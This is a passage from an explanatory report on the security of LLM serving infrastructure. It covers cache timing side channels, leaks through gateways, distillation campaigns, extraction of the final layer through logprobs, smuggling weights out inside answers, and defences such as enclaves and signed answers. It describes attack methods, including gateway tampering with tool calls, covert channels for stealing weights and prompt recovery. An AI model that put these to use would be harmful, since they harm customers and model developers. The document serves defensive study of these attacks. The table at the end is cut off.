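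Losing the prefix cache can also cost the customer money. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 cost $0.20 to read from the cache and $10 to write to it for five minutes. When an agent resends a conversation with 100,000 cached tokens, those tokens cost 2 cents. If an intruder has discarded them from the cache and the service bills the miss as usual, they cost $1.

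Billing rules can shift that loss to the model's developer. OpenAI guarantees a minimum lifetime for the cached price, but not that the server will reuse the stored results during that time. If an intruder discarded those results early, OpenAI might have to repeat the work at its own expense, and the customer would notice only a slower answer.

### Seeing who sends the same text

vLLM's scheduler keeps a list of the blocks each request uses. If two requests point to the same block, their prompts began with the same text, and the intruder knows this immediately and with certainty. Suppose two companies and a bank all use the same contract-review application, and their prompts suddenly open with the same unpublished agreement. That could reveal a merger before anyone announces it.

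The match has to start at the first token, so it would fail if each company's own instructions came before the agreement. The scheduler may also identify requests only by number, in which case the intruder would need the gateway's records to name the customers.

vLLM can add a secret value, called a salt, to the hash of a prompt's first block, so that only requests with the same salt share cached results. This hides matches from other customers and from anyone who sees only the hashes. An intruder in a scheduler that holds the token IDs can still compare the prompts directly.

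The cached results are also valuable to an attacker, but they normally sit in the worker's memory, outside the scheduler's records. Some systems move them to other storage. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the results from just one of the model's layers are enough to recover the prompt. A store of cached results therefore needs the same protection as a store of prompts.

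### What outsiders can infer from a shared cache

Ordinary customers can't see the scheduler's records, but a prompt whose opening is already cached usually gets a faster answer. If customers share a cache, one of them can send a guess and judge from the response time whether someone else recently sent the same text. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) described this risk in shared serving systems.

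Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The researchers compared 250 response times for these partly matching prompts with 250 for entirely new prompts, and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

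Researchers found caching at eight providers, seven of which, including OpenAI, shared a cache among all their customers. At OpenAI, the sharing affected a model that turns text into numbers for search, while the chat model they tested shared its cache only within an organisation. After the researchers reported the problem, at least five providers made changes, and OpenAI stopped sharing that cache among all customers.

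Gu and colleagues' audit confirmed guesses about prompts, but their attempts to extract unknown prompts token by token failed. This was because a single wrong token ends the match and each guess enters the cache, where it can make a later test look correct.

In a laboratory, Wu and colleagues recovered users' text by watching the order in which answers arrived. The inference engine SGLang can serve requests with the longest cached match first, so an attacker can tell from the order which guess was right. With Llama2-13B on one GPU, the attack fully or partly recovered the text in 99% of cases when the attacker knew the surrounding template. Without any background knowledge, the success rate was 95%. The researchers reported the attack to SGLang's developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance, and ByteDance acknowledged it.

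Other traffic makes response time a much less reliable sign of whether a prompt is cached. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) found that the gap between cached and uncached response times on a live vLLM server shrank from 0.78 to 0.21 standard deviations when two programs sent extra requests. Adding more programs made no clear further difference. The server was small and tests with SGLang were inconclusive, but the vLLM results suggest that tests on quiet machines overstate the danger.

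Third-party gateways reopened some of the leaks that providers had closed. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found no cache sharing between accounts that connected directly to OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks in late 2025. When the same requests went through OpenRouter, some cache sharing occurred at all three providers. At Groq, every test request hit text that another account had cached, while at OpenAI only 4.8% did. OpenRouter had sent everyone's requests under its own account, so the providers saw a single customer. The sharing disappeared when users supplied their own provider keys.

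*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found the same fault in five open-source gateways, including LiteLLM. None tied customers to separate provider accounts by default. On OpenRouter, 12 of 28 popular closed models had at least one route with sharing. One had no sharing on the route tested, and the other 15 gave no clear result or were not tested.

This study used the number of cached tokens that APIs report with each answer, which avoids the noise in timings. On one route, the researchers recovered eight consecutive words of a prompt sent from their own second account. They had only four candidates for each word, and the experiment took 258 requests, including controls. With 2,048 candidates per word, it would take 98,370. All the prompts they targeted were their own, and no theft of a real customer's prompt through a shared cache is publicly known.

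OpenAI and Anthropic say that different organisations never share a cache. Anthropic also separates the caches of workspaces within an organisation on most platforms, but Sun and colleagues note that it allows only 100 workspaces, so a gateway with more than 100 customers has to put some of them in the same workspace. OpenAI lets applications label each user's requests with a separate key and recommends doing so as a defence against "cache-hit probing".

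Complete separation is expensive because many customers' prompts begin with the same public instructions. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, it raised costs to 2.29 to 3.14 times those of a fully shared cache. Sharing only the public opening raised them by 1.7% to 2.5%.

Some gateways also have a semantic cache, which stores whole answers and returns one when a new question resembles an old one. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026), researchers planted entries that ordinary questions matched more than 86% of the time on average. The victim receives an answer the attacker prepared, which is worse than a leak, and the attacker doesn't need to control any component.

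### Whether requests in a batch affect each other's answers

Requests in a batch normally share hardware but not content. The main exception is in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many parts, called experts. In 2024, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona showed in a toy experiment that hostile requests could change another user's answer in the same batch. Each expert accepted a limited number of tokens, so the hostile requests could crowd out the victim's. The attack requires tokens to compete for places in an expert, which they don't do in many serving systems.

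More recent measurements show a small effect even without an attacker. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt in five different batches. In the first run, an ordinary model gave two different answers and a mixture-of-experts model gave four. When the researchers repeated the test five times, the counts fell to one and two. Rounding differences could explain this variation, and an intruder would struggle to steer it towards a particular answer.

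Newer methods of speeding up a model could make a request's answer depend more on the other requests in its batch. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) and *BASE* (2026) describe methods that choose experts for the batch as a whole, so that the worker has fewer to load. A token may then miss an expert it would have used if its request had run alone. *XShare* (2026) reports that a similar method can speed up batches of very different requests without losing accuracy, although more aggressive settings reduce it. If a developer used such a method, an intruder in the scheduler could make one customer's answers slightly worse by batching their requests with others that need different experts. This is an inference from how the methods work, and nobody appears to have tested it as an attack.

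## How far tokens alone lead towards the weights

Every answer carries some information about the weights that produced it. An attacker who has only tokens can train an imitation of the model on them and, if the API also returns probabilities, might calculate a small part of the weights. The attacker would also need to control an inference worker to extract all the weights through the answers.

### Training an imitation

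Distillation means sending many prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and training a weaker model, the student, on the answers so that it imitates the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Training adjusts the student's own weights until its answers resemble the teacher's, and the student never receives the teacher's weights.

Anthropic has accused several Chinese firms of doing this to Claude without permission. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. The campaigns in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) are mostly much larger. The table compares the campaigns with the hypothetical service, which handles 10 million requests a day.

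| Firm | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed to it | Time the hypothetical service takes to handle as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 15 days |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 2.3 days |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 29 hours |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 8 hours |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 1 hour |

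These counts depend on Anthropic's judgement of who was behind each account, and they have changed. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told US lawmakers in an earlier letter that Alibaba's campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

None of these firms is known to have broken into a gateway. They mostly used fraudulent accounts, often through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Some resellers saved their users' conversations and sold them. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on conversations bought this way, and that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect users' conversations. In these cases, the conversations used for distillation were collected at a gateway by the gateway's own operator.

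### What a compromised gateway would add

An intruder in a developer's gateway could copy other customers' exchanges. Anthropic looks for distillation in the volume, repetition and narrow focus of an account's requests, then bans the account. This wouldn't stop an intruder who only copies traffic, because they send no requests and have no account to ban. They also pay nothing for the exchanges. The developer could still notice the copied data leaving its network.

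At the hypothetical service's average exchange length, the 16 million exchanges from February would take up about 307 gigabytes. An intruder on one of the service's fifty gateway machines would see 200,000 exchanges a day, so collecting 16 million would take 80 days.

The intruder is at a disadvantage because they can't choose the questions. The firms designed their prompts to draw out particular skills, above all coding, tool use and reasoning, whereas ordinary traffic includes a lot of small talk and repetition. Real conversations are evidently still useful for training, since according to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved its own customers' sessions and replayed them through Claude to produce training data.

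Compromising the gateway would help attackers most with models that the public can't use. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. It also reports that Zhipu tried to distil hacking skills from Claude Fable, gave up because the safeguards interfered, and switched to models it considered less well protected. An intruder who could read vetted customers' traffic would get answers that access rules and safeguards keep from everybody else.

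The intruder might also get the model's full reasoning, which most of these campaigns tried hard to obtain. Customers see only a summary, but Anthropic's API looks up the full version in later calls, so an intruder who controlled the component that does this could probably read it.

Attackers who control routing can also use it to collect training data. Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented the answers as Kimi's and saved at least some of them. An intruder in a third-party gateway could similarly send customers' requests to a stronger model and keep the answers, while the gateway's operator paid. Customers would be unlikely to complain, because the answers would be better than those from the model they had requested.

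### How much capability transfers

The quality of the resulting imitations is much less certain. In its own research, Anthropic found that distillation significantly improved a student's coding, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a student can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking from exchanges that contain little about either, and that the teacher's safeguards don't transfer. Anthropic gives no figures for these findings.

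*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation the core of six firms' development strategy. The agencies say distillation significantly shortened the firms' development times and cut their costs. They also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

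Neither Anthropic nor the agencies show how well the firms' models would have done without this data, so its effect can't be measured from what they report. Both also have an interest in the subject, as does Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes him as attributing the accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance. Tian is right that distillation is a common technique, but Anthropic agrees and objects to the fraud and the lack of permission.

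*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that models distilled through queries alone typically perform significantly worse than the original. This is compatible with Anthropic's findings, because a distilled model can improve a lot and still be well behind the original. The attacker also needs a capable student model and the computing power to train it, and has to collect fresh data when the original improves. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

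Distillation therefore weakens the claim that the weights are safe if attackers compromise only the components that handle tokens. The attackers do not obtain the weights, but they can train another model on the outputs and copy some of the capabilities that make the weights valuable.

### What log-probabilities reveal

An ordinary answer shows only which tokens the model chose. Log-probabilities also show how probable the alternatives were, so a student model can learn more from each token. They also give direct evidence about one part of the weights.

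Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this evidence to recover the final layer of ada and babbage, two small OpenAI models, with the company's permission. Just before choosing a token, a model represents the text so far as a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's width. The final layer, *W*, turns this list into one score for every token in the vocabulary:

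scores = W × (list of h numbers)

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. The LLaMA models in the paper have 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192, so each set of 32,000 scores contains at most 8,192 independent numbers.

Suppose a toy model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. Each prompt produces a list of 1,000 scores, but every list is a mixture of the same two columns of *W*. Once an attacker has two lists that aren't multiples of each other, any third list is a mixture of those two. The number of lists needed before this happens is the model's width, and together those lists determine *W*, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

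Recovering the layer cost about $4 for ada and $12 for babbage, whose widths are 1,024 and 2,048. The researchers also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo but withheld the numbers at OpenAI's request. They estimated that extracting the full layer would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but didn't do it, to protect the weights.

This was the first time anyone had extracted precise information about the weights of a production language model through its API, but it covered very little of the model. In the 65-billion-weight LLaMA, the final layer has about 262 million weights (8,192 × 32,000), or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, because those don't combine in such a simple way. They also saw no immediate practical use for the final layer itself.

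The attack no longer works in its original form, which combined log-probabilities with logit bias, a setting that lets customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they specify. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer reports that from 3 March 2024 logit bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer altered the log-probabilities it returned. A participant in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* dates the change to about 4 March and notes that the API could now return 20 alternatives per token instead of five.

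### Where the limits are enforced

It isn't public which component enforces these limits. The worker computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and some component cuts these down to the few that a customer may see. If the worker does this, an intruder in the gateway sees no more of the scores than customers do. If the worker sends extra scores and the API layer removes them, an intruder in that layer can read every score the worker sends.

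An attacker may need far more queries when an API restricts the scores it returns. Carlini and colleagues found the width of an open model, 2,048, from slightly more than 2,048 complete lists of scores. Recovering the final layer of ada, a model half as wide, through OpenAI's restricted API took up to 20 million queries.

Limits on requests have the same weakness. If the API layer rejects a forbidden combination of settings but the worker would accept it, an intruder in the API layer can skip the check and forward the request. A developer can prevent this by building the rule into the worker's software. A cap on the number of suspicious queries is harder to move there, because each worker receives only some of an account's requests and the total has to come from a rate limiter or some other shared record. The safest limits are therefore those that a worker can apply to each request without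 information about any others. Even if all the limits failed, the known method would give an attacker one layer of the model's weights.

### Weights leaving through the answers

An attacker who can't reach the stored weights with stolen credentials might take over an inference worker, where the weights are already in memory. The attacker then has to move a very large file out of a data centre that normally sends out text. A compromised worker could in principle put pieces of the file into its answers, which the data centre has to send out anyway.

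The answers have a limited capacity. If the vocabulary has about 131,000 tokens, each token can convey at most log₂(131,000), or about 17 bits. For the hypothetical service and a model with a terabyte of weights, this gives:

8 billion tokens a day × 17 bits = 136 billion bits, or 17 GB, a day

1,000 GB / 17 GB a day = about 59 days

To reach this speed, the attacker would have to control every worker and replace every answer with nonsense, which customers would notice almost immediately. If the attacker replaced only 1% of the answers, the transfer would take about 16 years. Even that estimate is too low, because answers that still made sense would carry far fewer than 17 bits per token.

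A compromised gateway could help by collecting the data. Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker receives the answers through fake or stolen accounts, so the time depends on how many accounts there are:

days = (size of the compressed weights) / (accounts × output per account per day × share of output carrying stolen data)

An intruder in the gateway can read the model's answers to every customer without needing accounts of their own. The first term in the denominator then rises from the number of accounts the attacker controls to the number held by all customers.

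A compromised gateway could do more damage by not enforcing a limit on outgoing data. The figure of 59 days assumes that only tokens can leave. If only the gateway checks this, an intruder who controls it can let the worker send the file directly, and a one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second. If a separate network device instead caps outgoing traffic at 32 gigabytes a day, the size of the service's daily answers as plain text, the same file takes at least 31 days, even if the device can't tell text from other data. A real cap would have to be looser, to allow for formatting and busy days. The cap works only if an intruder in the gateway or the worker can't change it.

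Compressing the model into a smaller file could shorten all of these times. A thief can compress a model much further than its developers, who need it to run efficiently, because the thief can accept having to train it more before it works properly. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, sixteenfold and then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the number used in its original training. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 1.6%.

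At that ratio, the theft would take less than four days instead of 59, and the attacker would be less likely to get caught. If the defender has a chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, a theft lasting *T* days goes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1%, that probability is 55% for 59 days and 96% for four.

It isn't clear that a frontier model would compress as much. Brown and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and didn't test whether the compressed model works. The sixteenfold figure is also relative to weights stored in 16 bits each. If the terabyte of weights is already in a 4-bit format, reducing it to the 1.15 bits per weight that they achieved shrinks it only 3.5-fold, and the minimum time is about 17 days.

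### Checking answers for stolen weights

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a separate server recompute a random sample of answers using Token-DiFR, the seed-based replay method that can also detect a substituted model. The model, prompt and seed together determine almost every token that an honest worker outputs. In the paper's experiments, rounding differences left the next token undetermined at only about 2% of positions. To carry other data in its answers, a worker would have to depart from the expected tokens or use only those undetermined positions.

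They tested the method on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the tokens the verifier accepts can carry less than 0.5% of the information that unchecked tokens can, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. This slows theft at least 200-fold. If a service sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a terabyte of weights would take more than 200 days instead of one. The 0.5% is an upper limit calculated from the accepted tokens, so an actual attack would probably be slower.

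For the hypothetical service, the same factor turns 59 days into 32 years. If the attacker can also compress the weights sixteenfold, the time falls to about two years, which a patient attacker might accept if the model would still be useful by then.

The server can check a random sample of answers rather than all of them. If 1% of answers carry stolen data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. But a single strange token is weak evidence, because about 0.1% of the tokens that Qwen3-30B-A3B generated honestly got the worst possible score on the main test. At that rate, the hypothetical service would find 8 million such tokens a day if it checked every token. The developer therefore has to combine evidence from many tokens for each user or machine, and Rinberg and colleagues leave open how best to do that.

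Their method tolerates a fully compromised worker but depends on an accurate log of every prompt, answer and seed, which the API server writes in the proposed design. An intruder who controlled both the worker and the API server could log the answer the model should have given but send out a different one, and the verifier would not detect the substitution. Protecting the weights would therefore depend partly on securing the API server, even though it holds no weights.

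The developer can avoid this by recording answers on a separate device between the workers and the gateway. Rinberg and colleagues suggest signing the records with a key that only this device holds, so that any later change can be detected. They also warn that the guarantees become much weaker if an attacker can influence the random seeds, so neither the gateway nor the worker should be able to choose them freely. The log covers only traffic that passes through the device, so the developer also has to block every other route out of the workers. Otherwise, a thief could send the file another way without altering the answers.

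## Encrypting past the gateway and proving where an answer came from

Attackers gain a lot by compromising a token-only tier because its components hold readable text and answers carry no proof of which machine computed them. Encryption can hide the text from most components, and signatures on answers let customers detect changes.

### An attested gateway step by step

Xie and colleagues call their gateway AEGIS. The one small program in it that handles text runs inside the enclave, which even the machine's operator can't read or alter. The hardware computes a hash of the program, called its measurement, and signs a statement containing it. Checking this statement from outside is called attestation. A request goes through these steps:

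1. The operator publishes the enclave's source code and records its measurement in a public log. The customer reviews the code, builds it and confirms that it gives the same measurement.
2. A helper program on the customer's machine sends the enclave a random number. The signed statement that comes back contains the measurement, the random number and a hash of the certificate for this connection.
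3. The helper compares all three with what it expects. It sends the prompt and the customer's gateway key only if they match.
4. The enclave decrypts the request and gives the host the gateway key and a few labels, such as the model's name. The host checks the key, picks an account and supplies that account's provider key.
5. The enclave looks up the provider's address in a list built into its own code and forwards the request unchanged over a new encrypted connection.
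6. The answer returns the same way. The host sees ciphertext and receives token counts, status and timing for the bill.

The random number prevents a dishonest operator from reusing an old statement. The certificate's hash prevents the operator from showing a genuine enclave's statement while decrypting the connection elsewhere.

The researchers tried four attacks on both an ordinary gateway and AEGIS: changing tool calls, replacing software packages with malicious ones that had similar names, making such changes only under chosen conditions, and searching the traffic for secrets. All four worked on the ordinary gateway but failed on AEGIS, as expected from its design, since each attack requires readable text. AEGIS is also sturdier than the client-side checks, which a subtler command might evade, because it prevents the attacker from writing any command at all.

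Attestation identifies the enclave's code but doesn't show that the code is safe. Xie and colleagues therefore kept the trusted part to 851 lines. By a broader count it has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the closest open-source alternative, which also converts requests inside its enclave. To test whether customers could realistically review the code, the researchers planted ten faults in it and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. The pilot was small, and the researchers chose the faults themselves.

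Few customers will repeat that review for every release. The design also lets a client accept a new measurement signed by a key it already trusts. This is convenient, but it would not protect against an attack like the one on LiteLLM in October, when the project's own pipeline signed the malware.

AEGIS adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay code without an enclave adds 3.7, so the protection accounts for 2 milliseconds, plus another 12 to open each session. An agent that makes 100 small calls would finish about 0.6 seconds later. The delay grows to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request, or roughly 250,000 tokens. At that size, 100 calls would take about 5 seconds longer, which is still small compared with the time the model takes to process them.

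### What an attested gateway still gives away

The host can still see the account, length, timing and token use, which can reveal some of the text. When a service streams an answer token by token, the size of each encrypted piece shows roughly how long the token is. Earlier researchers reconstructed text from sequences of these lengths. Xie and colleagues point out that a gateway operator is better placed to do this than an eavesdropper, because the operator can send known text through its own accounts and train a model on the resulting sizes. Padding every piece to a standard size inside the enclave would hide the lengths.

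The host also stores the provider keys and receives the customers' gateway keys, so AEGIS would not have prevented the key thefts of 2026. But it would have kept the same intruders from reading prompts.

The design also assumes an honest provider. AEGIS protects text only until the model developer's gateway decrypts it, so an intruder there can read and alter everything AEGIS relays. Only the developer can close this gap, although a customer can add AEGIS without the developer's help.

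### Encryption to the inference machine

The developer has to run the model inside protected hardware to keep text from its own gateway. The customer's software checks the inference machine's attestation and encrypts the request so that only that machine can decrypt it. The gateway and router then pass on ciphertext. Messaging apps encrypt text between two people so that the provider can't read it, but Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) notes that a chatbot's provider is often one of the endpoints. Some machine has to process the unencrypted prompt, so the aim is to make that machine as small and easy to check as possible.

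Prompt assembly and the tokenizer both need the unencrypted text, so they have to move inside the protected machine. The protection must also cover the GPU. A white paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, describes two approaches. An accelerator such as a GPU can provide isolation itself, or the developer can connect it to an enclave on the machine's main processor.

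A small company already does this on hardware in Microsoft's Azure cloud. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes its journal app, which can send work to a model on a protected machine. Before the app sends any text or credentials, it checks signed evidence from the AMD processor and the NVIDIA GPU, along with a signed record of what the machine loaded when it started. It also refuses processors with outdated firmware. If any check fails, it sends nothing. The expected values are part of the open-source app, so the company can't change what the app accepts without visibly releasing a new version.

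This arrangement can also protect the weights. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a developer can encrypt them so that only the protected machines can decrypt them. An intruder who moved from a gateway to the storage system would find only ciphertext there.

Large companies were at very different stages in late 2026. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs models for Apple Intelligence, was in regular use, and *OpenPcc* (2026) describes it as the state of the art. The same paper says outsiders can hardly verify Google's Private AI Compute, because Google offers neither the source code nor the compiled program for inspection.

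OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers on 25 November. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the product processes prompts and answers in attested hardware, where OpenAI's own engineers are not supposed to be able to read them. The product is in alpha and has no date for general release. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes encrypted inference in a product that Cohere, a Canadian developer, already sells. Cohere also plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can check it.

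Anthropic does not appear to offer an equivalent. *OpenPcc* describes Anthropic's white paper as a high-level overview without a deployable implementation. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers keep stored logs in their own cloud under their own keys, while Anthropic runs the misuse detection, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. An intruder would have no central store of those customers' logs to copy, but live requests would still pass through Anthropic's gateway as readable text.

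### Three failures in November 2026

Some smaller services have run models in enclaves for longer, with discouraging results. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes three failures, none of which required breaking the hardware.

Phala runs all its models in enclaves and was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed after HD Moore's study, which planted fake credentials in prompts. Attackers breached a server running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so the enclave's protection was not in use. They also needed to break into a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. Three removals are far too few to show that enclave-based services are less safe than others, although one in three is a high share for services that, as Miller notes, carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic.

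NEAR AI's enclave was working, but the code inside it was flawed. An administrative interface in SGLang had no password, and a flaw in NEAR AI's own proxy let an outsider reach it. The source code was public, and reviewers at another company had noted the missing password as early as August, but they overlooked the proxy flaw and didn't realize that the interface could be used to run code.

The third case is a gateway, Venice, which resells access to models in other companies' enclaves and passes on encrypted prompts. The enclave encrypts each answer with a key sent in a field outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrites that field every time. Anyone who controlled the server could substitute their own key and read the answers. A researcher reported this in November, after four volunteer reviews of the same code, including one by Miller, had missed it. Miller doesn't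 report that anyone exploited it.

These cases show that customers can learn little from the word "encrypted" on a product page about what a compromised gateway can do. Miller argues that a properly used enclave would have stopped the Phala attack, so the cases don't prove the approach mistaken. Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software behind these services.

### Signing each answer

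A signature lets a customer detect a changed answer, but it doesn't hide anything from the gateway. The signer uses a private key to produce a short code from the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code matches the data. A gateway without the private key can't produce a valid signature for a changed answer.

Luo and colleagues propose a scheme called sign-c, which signs only the parts of an answer that cause software to act. A component on the developer's side signs this record:

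b = (session, turn, H(request), H(action))

*H* is a hash, and the action consists of the ordered tool calls and the field giving the client the reason the model stopped. In the earlier budget meeting example, the action is the calendar invitation. If an intruder replaces Priya's address, a small program beside the office manager's assistant computes a different hash and rejects the call. Including the session and turn prevents the intruder from reusing an old signed invitation.

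Signing the whole message would cause false alarms, because honest gateways often reorder fields or change the spacing. The scheme first converts the tool calls to a standard form that these changes don't affect. In the tests, it rejected all 411 altered coding answers and accepted all 694 unaltered answers from simulated agent tasks. On those agent tasks, it reduced the attacker's success rate from 74.6% to zero. The users' own tasks succeeded 80.9% of the time under attack, compared with 87.2% without an attack. The scheme added about 3 milliseconds per call, while the model took a median of 17.8 seconds.

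An intruder could also remove the signature. The customer's software therefore has to be set up in advance to require a signature on this developer's answers and to treat a missing one as an attack. It also has to get the developer's public key by a path that the gateway doesn't control, either directly from the developer or bundled with the software itself.

The scheme doesn't sign ordinary prose, so an intruder could still change the sentence that the manager reads, perhaps to ask for the budget by email. Luo and colleagues also haven't tested the scheme on answers that a gateway reassembles from a stream or converts from one provider's format to another's.

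### Streams and legitimate changes

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a broader signature scheme that covers the whole answer and links it to the request. The customer chooses which fields of the request the signature covers, and can also list fields that must be absent. Listing absent fields lets the customer detect harmful settings added by an intruder, such as a low reasoning effort inserted at the gateway when the customer specified none.

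Streaming makes this harder because the answer arrives in fragments, and an agent may act on an early tool call before the last fragment arrives. AEX links the fragments in a chain of hashes:

c₀ = H(hash of the request)

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, H(i, fragment i))

Altering, dropping or reordering any fragment changes every later value. The signer signs the final value, so a client can detect when the end of an answer is missing. The signer can also sign intermediate values. If it signs the value after fragment 5, the client can verify that the first five fragments are genuine and safely act on a tool call they contain.

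Gateways also change answers for good reasons, such as removing card numbers. In AEX, the original signer signs the hash of the original answer, and the gateway signs a receipt that records the change and links the original hash to the new one. The customer can verify who changed the answer, but not that the gateway removed only card numbers. A changed answer also can't have checkpoints, so the customer's software has to wait for the whole answer before it can trust any of it, which would slow down an agent that normally starts work early. AEGIS avoids this delay by protecting each fragment as it arrives, but its gateway can't change anything.

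AEX has run only on one machine with a simulated model, and nobody has shown that it works with a real provider. Its 60 automated tests passed, and checking an answer took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds.

No major model developer appears to have adopted either scheme. Some enclave gateways do sign answers, and Phala's *Private Inference* advertises a signed receipt with each one. The gateway signs these receipts, so they show what the gateway relayed, which may not be what a closed model's developer sent.

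### What a signature proves

A signature proves who signed an answer, which is useful only if an intruder doesn't control the signer. If the developer's API layer holds the signing key, a customer can detect changes by a third-party gateway but not by an intruder in the API layer, who can sign altered answers. The key would be safer in the inference worker, but in OpenAI's stack the worker produces token IDs, and the API layer turns them into text and tool calls. The worker could therefore sign only the tokens, and the customer's software would need to convert them itself or trust a receipt from the API layer.

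Signing an answer doesn't keep it secret, because a gateway can still copy the answer and any passwords in it without affecting the signature. Luo and colleagues add optional encryption for this reason, but it ends at the developer's signing component rather than at the model.

A signature is also reliable evidence of the model version only if the signer knows which version ran. Suppose a compromised router sends a request for the newest model to last year's version. If the API layer signs the answer along with the requested name, the signature is valid even though the name is wrong. A hash of the loaded weights, supplied by the worker, is much better evidence, and so is an attestation that covers the weights. Guan says that AEX doesn't prove which weights produced an answer or that the developer added no hidden prompt. Statistical audits are therefore still useful for checking whether the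 answers fit the claimed model.

### What developers give up

Much of a serving stack depends on plaintext. Luo and colleagues note that encrypting the whole request would hide the model's name, which a gateway needs for routing, so their encryption leaves such fields readable. Encryption also hides the text that a router uses to look for cached prefixes. AEGIS gives its host a session label, which is presumably enough to keep one conversation on the same account but can't show that two conversations begin with the same text, so developers would lose some of the savings from prefix caching.

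Detecting misuse is a more serious problem. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some risks become visible only across several interactions, while checks compatible with zero retention look at each one separately. Anthropic responded by requiring business customers of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI is testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions and sends the company a narrowly defined signal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* reports that the system limits staff access to the underlying content. This protects customers from curious employees but makes false alarms harder to recognise. Running the safety checks beside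 the model in protected hardware would also stop an intruder in the API layer from interfering with them.

Encryption also makes faults harder to investigate. Anthropic's engineers already had trouble investigating the misrouted requests of 2025 because privacy controls kept them from reading many of the affected conversations. The proposed check for stolen weights would face the same problem because it replays answers from a readable log. If workers encrypt their answers before sending them, the developer has to put the log and the verifier inside the protected area too.

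Researchers have sometimes broken the enclave hardware itself. Xie and colleagues cite attacks that infer an enclave's secrets from side effects of its work, and one called Foreshadow that extracted keys from Intel's SGX enclaves. Their own prototype uses a different type of enclave, made by Amazon, which they assume is secure. Enclaves still make an intruder's task much harder, but a customer with very valuable secrets should not assume they are unbreakable.

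### Which gains remain

None of these measures forces a gateway to deliver a request. Luo and colleagues point out that under their scheme a malicious gateway can only refuse to forward traffic, and that customers would notice this. A delay of a few seconds is less obvious because it looks like a busy service. Customers can keep a second route to a model in case of outages, but that route needs the same protection. Otherwise, an attacker could cause failures to push the customer's software onto an unprotected connection.

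The table assumes that the enclaves' hardware and code are sound. "Attested gateway" means a third-party gateway like AEGIS, which has no effect on an intruder inside the developer's stack.

| Attacker's gain | Attested gateway | Encryption to the inference machine | Signed answers | Other measures |
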